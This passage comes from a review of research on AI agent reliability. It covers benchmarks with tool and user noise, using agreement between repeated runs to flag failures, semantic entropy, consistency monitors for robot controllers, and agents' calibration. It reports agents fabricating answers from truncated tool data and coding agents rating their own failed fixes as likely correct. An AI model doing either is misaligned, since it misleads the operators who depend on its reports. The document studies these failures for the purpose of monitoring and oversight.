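Tool noise lowered success more than user noise did on τ²-bench. Average success fell from 0.64 to 0.42 under tool noise and to 0.56 under user noise, while GPT-5.2's success fell from 0.81 to 0.61 and 0.72, respectively. The difference almost disappeared on VitaBench, where average success fell from 0.41 to 0.32 under tool noise and 0.33 under user noise. The researchers' explanation for the larger effect of tool noise is that a model can use common sense to interpret a muddled sentence, but has no comparable way to work out what a broken tool should have returned.

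They call contradictions the most harmful user noise and say that ambiguity does only limited damage, but their detailed results don't support this. All 17 models in the retail results did worse with ambiguous requests than with contradictory ones. On deliveries, the average success rate was 35% with ambiguous requests and 39% with contradictory ones. Contradictions did more harm only for in-store services, by about two percentage points.

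For tools, they name execution failures as the most harmful. These are the average success rates, in per cent, of the 16 models in their breakdown of tool noise:

| Tasks | No noise | Execution failure | Incomplete response | Erroneous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 48 | 21 | 43 | 42 |
| In-store services | 55 | 38 | 29 | 51 |
| Retail | 72 | 32 | 39 | 48 |

Execution failures were worst for deliveries and retail, though incomplete responses were worse for in-store services. Wrong values did much less harm than execution failures throughout, which seems to conflict with the evidence that silent faults are more dangerous. The scoring explains at least part of this, because a success rate counts an honest "I can't reach the booking system" and a confident wrong answer as equal failures. A tool that never responds can also make success impossible, while a wrong value lowers the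 score only if the final action depends on it. The airline would still much prefer the honest failure, because its staff can take over.

These averages are only a rough guide, because the detailed tables contain signs of copying errors. In the airline results, which the table above omits, all 16 models score the same, to within 0.1 of a point, on ambiguous requests as on misleading tool content, and their scores for boundary probing are identical to their scores without noise. Some in-store results are duplicates too. The airline scores also seem to come from only about 12 tasks, since the researchers sampled a quarter of each set.

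For most models, noise in the middle of a run lowered success more than noise near the start or end. The researchers suggest that agents are cautious early on, when they know little, and have few choices left near the end. In the middle, they commit to decisions based on the information they have gathered, so they are more likely to accept a false result as true.

### Rewording and faults together

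Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combined three kinds of stress in a "reliability surface":

R(k, ε, λ) = average chance that all k runs of a task succeed

where ε is the intensity of rewording and λ is the level of tool faults. Gupta measured it with two runs per setting, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. At the higher fault level, 17.5% of calls were meant to return a timeout, a rate-limit error, partial data, a changed format or stale data. The 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a run succeeded if it left the system in the right state.

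With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% on the original tasks (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% at the highest level of rewording (141 of 160). Both figures pool runs with and without faults, so the fall measures the effect of rewording rather than of failing tools. Each of the 20 tasks contributes eight runs, so two tasks that always failed after rewording would be enough to produce the whole fall of 14 runs. The Princeton examples showed that rewording can easily change a task's meaning, so two faulty rewrites among 20 would not be surprising.

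In separate tests of faults without rewording, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most harmful, but chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between timeouts and rate limits about one time in five.

The paper also compares two scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent writes down what went wrong before it tries again. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). The paper takes this as evidence that simpler agents cope better, though a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. A chart in the paper shows losses from faults of 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 points for Reflexion. Those numbers match the losses from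 rewording in one of the paper's tables and conflict with the near-perfect results on faults alone, so the chart is probably mislabelled.

### Why agents in the Princeton study coped so well

Rabanser and colleagues found that faults barely affected most of their 15 agents. The robustness ratio was close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. They found it counterintuitive that agents handled technical failures well but had trouble with reworded requests.

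Their protocol accounts for much of the result. The software injects a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retries the call itself before the agent sees anything. It makes up to three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a run of ten calls, the agent would meet at least one fault 19% of the time, compared with 85% at Gupta's rate. About 90% of the Princeton faults are also plain error messages. Truncated data makes up 5%, or roughly one call in 1,000, and no fault is a plausible wrong value.

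The result still isn't trivial. If every fault that reached the agent had been fatal, the ratio for ten-call runs would have been about 0.81, so agents clearly recovered from many of them. The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Faults that reach the agent | Does a repeated call work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Random, about 2% of calls | Usually | Accuracy almost unchanged |
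| Gupta | Random, 17.5% of calls | Usually | 77 of 80 runs succeed |
| Kraishan | One per run | Usually | Normal variation for three of four faults |
| *AgentNoiseBench* | Tuned to do harm, rate not stated | Not stated | Success falls 34% under tool noise on τ²-bench |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Aimed at a chosen call in each task | Never for six of nine faults | 46% of answers correct |

Whether a retry can work matters more than the fault rate. If 17.5% of calls fail at random, three attempts in a row will all fail only 0.5% of the time, so an agent that keeps retrying will nearly always succeed. Retrying doesn't help when the fault is permanent. Gupta's tasks were also easy, averaging between two and about five calls. Two of the four agents in the study by Kaynar and colleagues ran on old Llama models that gave correct answers in only 19% and 33% of faulty runs.

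Weak models can't fully explain the difference between the Princeton study's results and those of *AgentNoiseBench*, because GPT-5.2 appears in both, and in *AgentNoiseBench* it lost a quarter of its score to tool noise on τ²-bench. The cause could be a higher fault rate, noise that persists when the agent retries, or the tuning of the noise. The published details aren't enough to separate these causes. Running GPT-5.2 on the same tasks with random noise and then with tuned noise, at the same stated rate, would show how much the tuning matters. Until somebody does this, the Princeton result is good evidence that agents cope with occasional, temporary, announced faults, but it provides almost no evidence about silent ones.

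### Does reasoning make agents more robust?

The researchers behind *AgentNoiseBench* say that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that models which reason at length before answering were less robust in most scenarios. They suggest that such models treat noise as a meaningful signal and build elaborate justifications around it. However, the averages in their main table point mostly the other way. These are the shares of the noise-free score that each group lost:

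| Tasks and noise | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tool noise | 37.7% | 30.6% |
| τ²-bench, user noise | 12.5% | 9.9% |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 25.7% | 20.2% |
| VitaBench, user noise | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| Search, tool noise | 17.8% | 22.4% |

Reasoning models lost a smaller share everywhere except on search questions. However, the groups contain different models, and the reasoning group includes stronger ones such as GPT-5.2. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is fairer. Of the eight models in both groups, six lost a smaller share with reasoning under tool noise on τ²-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss fell from 32% to 22%, while both Gemini models lost slightly more with reasoning. On search questions, these eight models show no clear pattern.

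Kaynar and colleagues also found a benefit. When they stopped their agents from reasoning step by step, fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points.

Kraishan found no such advantage when comparing three reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning relatives. The reasoning models reacted to faults less often (by 9.3 percentage points), changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), and recovered about equally often. The lower reaction rate may partly reflect the measurement, because the judge saw only what the agent wrote after the faulty result. A model that spotted the problem in its private reasoning and changed course without saying so would count as not having noticed. That would fit the higher rate of changed actions, but not the fact that recovery didn't improve.

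Together, the results suggest that reasoning helps modestly on tool-using tasks, but they don't show that it makes an agent good at spotting plausible wrong values. Even DeepSeek-V4, the reasoning model that fabricated least in the study by Kaynar and colleagues, did so in 27% of its runs with truncated data.

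## Using disagreement between runs to detect failure

Unlike a benchmark task, a new message from a passenger has no answer key, but the airline can run its agent on the message several times and compare the results. As with reworded requests, if the runs disagree, at least one is wrong, and staff can take over the case. If every run reaches the same decision, that decision is more likely to be right, though how much more likely varies a great deal between models and tasks.

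### Agreement, coverage and selective risk

For a task that an agent runs k times, the agreement score is

s = (number of runs that give the commonest answer) / k

The operator accepts the commonest answer if s reaches a threshold and otherwise refers the task to a person. Two figures describe how well this kind of selective prediction works:

coverage = tasks accepted / all tasks

selective risk = accepted tasks with a wrong answer / tasks accepted

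Suppose the refund agent works out the amount due on ten requests, with five runs of each:

| Requests | Runs that give the commonest answer | Is that answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | No |
| 6 and 7 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| 9 | 3 of 5 | No |
| 10 | 2 of 5 | No |

If the airline accepts all ten answers, the selective risk is 30%. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts seven answers, one of which is wrong, so coverage is 70% and the risk falls to 14%. Requiring unanimity lowers coverage to 50% and raises the risk to 20%, because the airline loses two more right answers but still accepts the wrong one on request 5, which no threshold can reject.

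AUROC summarises the score over all thresholds. The table contains 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 13 of them and ties in five. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 15.5/21, or 0.74.

### Mehta's 8,000 runs

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require an agent to combine facts from two texts. Each question came with ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant. The agents used a ReAct scaffold with tools to search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Four models attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per question. The figures are percentages, except for AUROC:

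| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with at most 2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | AUROC | Accuracy when 3 runs agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 86.4 | 60.3 | 0.62 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 85.9 | 53.1 | 0.69 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 82.3 | 64.7 | 0.71 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 86.5 | 41.2 | 0.78 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Answering only when three runs agree raises accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the models but leaves about four in ten questions unanswered. The AUROC figures are somewhat inflated because Mehta reports the best of several consistency measures for each model on the same data.

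Gemini has the highest AUROC but gains only about one point from the filter. Its AUROC comes from counting different action sequences, while the filter compares answers. Gemini gave the same wrong answer in all three runs on about 17% of the questions (coverage multiplied by error rate), compared with 7% or 8% for the other models. It seems to have often reached the same wrong answer through different action sequences. Filtering by action sequences would have worked much better for Gemini. It used at most two different sequences on 122 of the 200 questions, and keeping only those questions would give 86.5% accuracy at 61% coverage, though measuring this took ten runs instead of three.

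Majority voting, in which the operator always takes the commonest answer, added only 0.1 to 2.0 points with three runs. With ten, Llama gained 4.4 points and Gemini lost 0.4. If each run is right with probability p and all the wrong answers are alike, the majority of three runs is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

Voting therefore helps on tasks that the agent usually gets right, raising an 80% success rate to 90%, but hurts on the others, lowering a 40% rate to 35%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on most of a set of hard science problems, and that neither agreement nor the model's token probabilities could identify those problems in advance. Mehta's explanation for the small gains is that one bad early search commits an agent to the wrong path, so its runs repeat the same errors instead of making different ones.

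Repeated runs also matter for comparing models. Mehta simulated 10,000 evaluations with one run per question, and 29.3% of them ranked the four models differently from the full data. These changes in ranking are unsurprising, because Claude and GPT-5 are only 1.9 points apart and Llama and Gemini are only 1.5 points apart. A different set of 200 questions might also reverse the order within these pairs, however many runs each model had.

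An agreement score is only meaningful for the sampling settings that produced it. In a small test on 20 questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut Claude's average number of distinct action sequences from 1.7 to 1.0, but accuracy stayed at 85%. At temperature zero, an operator could no longer use disagreement between runs to detect the remaining errors.

### Difficulty and stated confidence

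Hard questions might cause both disagreement and errors. To check, Mehta grouped the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easy questions, three models were still more accurate when their runs followed few different action sequences than when they followed many. The gap was 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, while Claude had no gap. On the 32 medium questions, all four models had a gap, though the groups were small.

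On the 36 hard questions, three of the four models did slightly worse on tasks where their runs were consistent. Part of the reason was strict marking, which rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient marking, all four models did better on consistent tasks than on inconsistent ones, by 9 to 16 points.

Adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. Much of the warning from disagreement therefore reflects how hard the question is. This matters less to the airline than to researchers, because the airline has no list of hard requests and could make one only by finding the right answers. The difficulty measure also includes each model's own results, so the adjustment probably removes some of the real signal.

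Mehta tested three models and found that disagreement between runs detected failure better than asking the models how confident they were, though asking takes less compute. On 100 questions with five runs each, the models' ratings of their own answers, from 0 to 100, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55, close to guessing, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement between runs. Combining the two didn't help.

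### Which differences to compare

An agent's runs can differ in their answers, the tools they call or the arguments they pass to those tools. Yagubyan marked all 1,140 runs in his study of office tasks as right or wrong. Where a model's tool sequences were similar between runs (a similarity of at least 0.90), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were less similar. Variation in arguments was not significantly correlated with success (r = 0.12), and he calls it benign.

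That conclusion is too strong. He counts any run that omits a required tool as a failure, and omitting a tool also makes the sequences less alike, so his scoring itself creates some of the link between sequence similarity and success. The significance levels he reports imply about 75 data points, and with so few, the true correlation for arguments could be as high as about 0.34, slightly more than the 0.32 he found for sequences. Some arguments also matter more than others. Variation in search phrases and date formats is harmless, but variation in the amount or card number of a refund is not. A sensible monitor would compare amounts and card numbers exactly and ignore the wording of searches.

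Yagubyan also recommends checking only the first two tool calls against a reference run, since 60% of the divergences began there. Mehta's data suggest that this check would detect failure poorly, because agreement on the second step predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. The check could flag runs that diverge early but still reach the right answer, and miss runs that agree all the way to a wrong one.

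### Semantic entropy

Free text needs a different comparison, because "We've refunded €120 to your card" and "Your €120 is on its way back" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement in meaning. In the procedure *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the tester samples K responses and compares them in pairs, using a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Two responses belong to the same cluster if each implies the other. The measure of disagreement is the entropy H of the clusters' shares, calculated as Intent-Sim does for readings of a request.

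*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada four times and answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". These answers form three clusters with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy H is 1.04, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four responses. All four answers are wrong, and the high entropy is a good reason not to trust any of them. If the model had wrongly answered Toronto all four times, H would have been 0.

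*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in measuring disagreement by clustering sampled responses. A handful of samples can miss meanings that the model would sometimes produce, and sorting responses into clusters ignores that some are nearly alike. Newer methods estimate how many meanings the sample missed, push the model to produce more varied alternatives, or replace clusters with degrees of similarity. The paper's own method adds the probabilities of the individual tokens in every response, but it still has trouble with errors that the model makes consistently and confidently.

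Entropy also doesn't identify the cause of disagreement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. Several acceptable answers raised the measured uncertainty even when the model could give one of them. Vagueness lowered it because the models' answers consistently followed one reading of the question. Semantic entropy's ability to rank good answers above bad ones scored 0.59 on the clear questions, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. The score fell to 0.43 for questions with several acceptable answers and to 0.44 when vague questions were mixed with clear ones.

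How the responses differ may be more informative than a single disagreement score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) had a second model read the responses and judge whether the question was ambiguous or the first model lacked knowledge. Clarifying the questions labelled ambiguous greatly reduced the disagreement, while clarifying the others had little effect.

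### Errors that every run repeats

Request 5 in the refund example shows the main weakness of all these methods, which is that they miss errors when the runs agree. In Mehta's study, between 5.5% and 10% of the questions had a wrong majority answer and at most two different action sequences. Some of these answers were right but worded unexpectedly (about 30% among the hard questions), and the rest were real errors that looked like confident successes. They made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so these methods would miss a larger share of the more consistent agent's failures.

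Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable response and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with only 0.36 to 0.54. A result near or below 0.5 largely follows from the definition, since the samples never disagree on these errors but sometimes disagree slightly on right answers. More troublingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors.

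Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on and off, so that nothing else differed. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ the number that give a particular answer a. If five runs give a wrong refund, four of €210 and one of €90, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. An operator who switches to a reasoning model should therefore expect fewer errors, and expect agreement to expose fewer of those that remain.

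The same level of agreement can come with different error rates in different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level on 62% of the cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong, though the two models were about equally accurate overall. The data came from students who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but a small controlled rerun found the same pattern of higher agreement at equal accuracy. These are older models on unusually hard questions, so the 48% figure can't be used to estimate error rates for current agents. But an operator can't assume that an agreement threshold chosen for one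 model will work for another.

Other signals can detect some of the failures that agreement misses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. For these answers, agreement between samples was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. The spread of probabilities over the other possible tokens did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73, but customers of a commercial model often can't see those probabilities.

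A second model can help detect some of the errors that a model repeats across runs. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. Adding this detector raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from between 0.75 and 0.86 to between 0.81 and 0.93. But errors by models from different companies aren't fully independent. Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

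### Shifts that mislead every run

A distribution shift can make all the runs give the same wrong answer where they previously agreed on the right one. Suppose three runs agree on 60 of the airline's 100 daily requests, and five of those 60 answers are wrong, a selective risk of 8%. The flight-status tool then starts to return old records, and all three runs refuse refunds to 20 passengers who deserve them. Coverage stays at 60% and the agreement scores don't change, but the selective risk rises to 25/60, or 42%.

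Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, measured how often systems that look up documents before answering give the same wrong answer in every sample. One question was which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the search returned material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five samples named Ramesses. Across six sets of questions, 59% of the errors showed no disagreement between samples when the system used ordinary text search, and 42% when it used a graph of linked facts. A model can also be consistently wrong with good documents, so bad retrieval doesn't explain all of these errors.

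Julka's remedy is to check the evidence as well as the answers. The system accepted an answer only if the samples agreed and both the retrieved passages and the graph supported it. Of the accepted answers, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers, but the system accepted only 7.7% of answers, which is too few for most uses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) instead varies the search queries, the documents and the reasoning between runs, and uses an average of 25 different documents per score, compared with 16 for other methods. Similarly, one run of the refund agent could check the status tool while another looks for a cancellation notice in the booking record.

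Other researchers have tested whether thresholds still work after a shift. They set a threshold on familiar questions to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a target, then change the questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one multiple-choice test accepted 28.8% of the answers on another, while a threshold set on that second test accepted 69.5%. For two other models, the threshold from the first test accepted none. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) had similar results. With two small models and a 5% error target, thresholds set only on familiar data accepted between 0% and 1.4% of shifted inputs. Adding consistency signals to the score didn't reduce the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded a looser target of 10%.

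A system that refers everything to staff is at least safe, and some results are more encouraging. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) transferred thresholds between two sets of long factual answers and kept the risk roughly on target. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained a confidence score on agreement in some languages and tested it in others, where its average error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. All of these tests used questions and answers, and none measured how well disagreement between a tool-calling agent's runs predicts failure before and after a shift, so the evidence for the refund agent is indirect.

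Mehta warns that filtering by agreement could also turn away rare kinds of request, or messages in minority languages, more often than others. The airline's Portuguese-speaking passengers might wait longer for refunds because more of their requests were referred, while the overall figures looked fine.

### Action consistency in robots

Researchers have tested robot controllers more directly under shift. Many of these controllers plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part, look again and make a new plan. The end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one, so a monitor can compare the two without repeating the task. If a robot's plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, it is probably about to fail.

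Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel on this idea. At each step it samples a batch of plans, measures the distance D between the old and new distributions over the moments they share, and adds up the distances:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

The consistency check raises an alarm when its score η exceeds a threshold that 95% of successful runs stayed below. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, changing the size of the box cut their success rate from 91% to 41%. On the changed boxes, the check caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. Methods that detect unfamiliar camera images caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful run, so they could not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones as the consistency check did.

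The disagreement detector caught only 44% of failures under shifts that mostly made the robots fail steadily, for example by stalling or drifting off. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that watches video of the robot and judges whether it is making progress. Together the two caught 93% of failures, but the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

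Later work found problems with the original check. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that it is less reliable when a situation allows several good actions, since a controller may switch between them harmlessly. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) found that sampling 32 plans at every step was also too slow for real-time control in its tests. Its version compares one old plan with one new one and divides the difference by how far the robot is moving, because a small mismatch matters more in delicate work. If the plans put the robot's hand 3 cm apart, the score is 0.3 when the hand is travelling 10 cm and 1.5 when it is travelling 2 cm. A second check measures how much the controller's internal activity differs from its activity in training. Together, the two checks slow the controller by 1.3% to 2.2%.

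Seligmann and colleagues tested the detectors on the altered robot tasks of *LIBERO-Plus*. They scored each one by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Controller | Sentinel's consistency check | One-plan consistency check | One-plan check plus internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Sentinel's check was the best of the six detectors tested on one controller and the worst on the other. This measure also falls when failures are rarer, which may exaggerate the drop between controllers but can't explain why the ranking reversed. An operator would need to test a detector on the controller it will monitor. *Rewind-IL* (2026) and *ActProbe* (2026) also compare overlapping plans. None of the consistency checks can be expected to catch a robot that confidently ignores its instructions, and Seligmann and colleagues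 suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases, as Sentinel does.

### What repeated runs cost, and when they are unsafe

Running the agent three times triples the cost. Mehta puts the price of three runs at $0.03 to $0.15 per question, so an airline with 1,000 daily requests of similar length would pay $30 to $150 a day. Staff time would cost much more. At GPT-5's rates, the agent would settle 552 of the requests and pass 448 to staff. It would get 66 of the 552 wrong, compared with 204 errors if it handled all 1,000 itself. An error rate of 12% among the requests it settles is still far too high for unsupervised refunds.

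Three agreeing runs are also fairly weak evidence of consistency. An agent that gives its most common answer only 60% of the time will give it in all three runs 22% of the time. Requiring more runs to agree would make the filter stricter, but it would cost more and lower coverage. In Mehta's study, requiring five identical answers from GPT-5 raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.2% and cut coverage from 55% to 48%.

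The greater danger is that each run can take real actions. Three complete runs of a successful refund could pay the passenger three times, and Yagubyan gives duplicate emails and conflicting calendar entries as other examples. Comparing the runs would also become unreliable, because one run can change the conditions for the next. If the agent cancels the booking in the first run, it may well refuse the request in the second because the booking is already cancelled, so the runs disagree although the agent made no mistake. Mehta avoided both problems by using tools that only read a fixed set of texts.

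The refund agent can avoid this by letting each run look up whatever it needs but stopping the run before any call that changes a record or moves money. The scaffold then compares the proposed calls and, if they match, carries out one. This works well when the only consequential action comes at the end. If later steps depend on the effects of earlier ones, each run needs its own copy of the environment. That is easy for a coding agent, whose files can be copied, but much harder for an agent that emails suppliers and has to wait for their replies.

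## Whether stated confidence warns of failure

Repeating a task to see whether the runs agree is expensive, and unsafe when every run can move money. A confidence score, which estimates the chance that a run succeeded, needs only one run. If the refund agent rated one decision at 95% and another at 40%, the airline could send the second to its staff. This helps only if decisions with low scores are wrong more often than those with high scores.

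### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask for it. After each run, Rabanser and colleagues showed the agent its whole conversation and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt told it to consider, among other things, whether it had met errors and how clear the task was. An agent that wrongly refuses a request because it didn't notice that a flight record was out of date has no errors to report, so it may well give a high rating.

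A second method uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it produced. For an action of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, a common score is their geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities. The third method has a separate model predict success from the trajectory. Some newer trajectory methods need only the text of the run, although the Princeton researchers call self-assessment the only method open to ordinary users of frontier models.

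### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. To measure it, testers sort N runs into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (runs in bin / N) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. AUROC measures it, as it did for agreement between runs:

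AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the confidence c, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It reflects both properties:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower is better, though the Princeton group subtracts the result from 1 so that higher is better.

Suppose three refund agents each succeed on 70% of requests:

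| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Always 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| E | 90% on successes, 60% on failures | 0.25 | 1 | 0.115 |
| F | Always 95% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Agent D is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no warning about any particular request. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Its successes and failures all have the same confidence score, so its AUROC is 0.5 if each tie counts as half, as in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's methodology. The formula in the Princeton paper gives ties no credit and would return 0. Agents E and F have the same calibration error, but E's scores separate every failure from every success, while F's separate none.

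Calibration still matters for deciding whether to use an agent at all. If a wrong decision costs 100 and a referral to staff costs 20, as with unclear requests, the airline should let the agent act only when its confidence is above 80%. Under this rule, the airline would refer all of Agent D's cases, at a cost of 20 per case. It would let Agent F act every time, at an average cost of 30 per case. With Agent E, it would refer only the failures, which brings the average cost to 6 per case.

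Small tests inflate expected calibration error (ECE). In a bin of ten runs with a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 12 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would appear miscalibrated.

### Better averages, few warnings

Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, and Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and it got worse in some of the most recent models. On GAIA, then, newer models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate more closely but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

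The researchers suggest that an agent can judge success more easily on τ-bench because there are few valid actions and the simulated customer's replies hint at whether it has succeeded. The τ-bench result is also less certain because, with 26 tasks, an agent that is 80% accurate has only about five tasks' worth of failures to rank.

Calibration improved, but from a very low starting point. The confidence score, which rose from 0.43 for the least accurate agent to 0.81 for the most accurate, is 1 minus the Brier score. If each agent had always stated its average success rate on each benchmark, the least accurate would have scored at least 0.86 and the most accurate at least 0.84. Even the most accurate agent's ratings therefore did slightly worse than its average success rates would have, and the airline could get those from an ordinary accuracy test.

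Wrong answer keys made agents look more overconfident than they were. Suppose an agent handles 40 of 50 requests correctly and always states 80% confidence. If faulty keys mark ten of its correct decisions as failures, its measured success rate drops to 60% and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. When the Princeton group removed the 24 airline tasks with known errors from τ-bench, predictability improved more than any other dimension, mostly because calibration improved. The group still describes every agent's overconfidence on τ-bench as severe, so faulty keys explain only part of it. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

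### Coding agents that approve their own failures

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each fix and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
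| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Broken tasks can explain at most part of the gap between the estimates and the actual success rates. About 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, according to OpenAI's audit, so some fixes counted as failures may have been correct. But even if every fix to a broken task had been correct, the success rates would have been about 65%, 52% and 57%, all below the estimates.

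Estimates made before the work began, without a fix to review, ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, though the differences were within chance. A plausible-looking fix may make the reviewer too confident. During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An operator who stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would therefore stop many that would have succeeded.

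Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added a field to a search, but the fix failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that a later function would drop the field. The bug-hunting prompt cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered confidence by about as much on successes (11 points) as on failures (12), so confidence became no better at distinguishing them. Simple recalibration, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success, cut the ECE to 0.01. It probably did so by moving nearly every estimate close to 35%, which would make GPT a version of Agent D. For Claude, the prompt lowered confidence twice as much on failures as on successes and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though this difference could also be due to chance.

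### Token probabilities and internal activity

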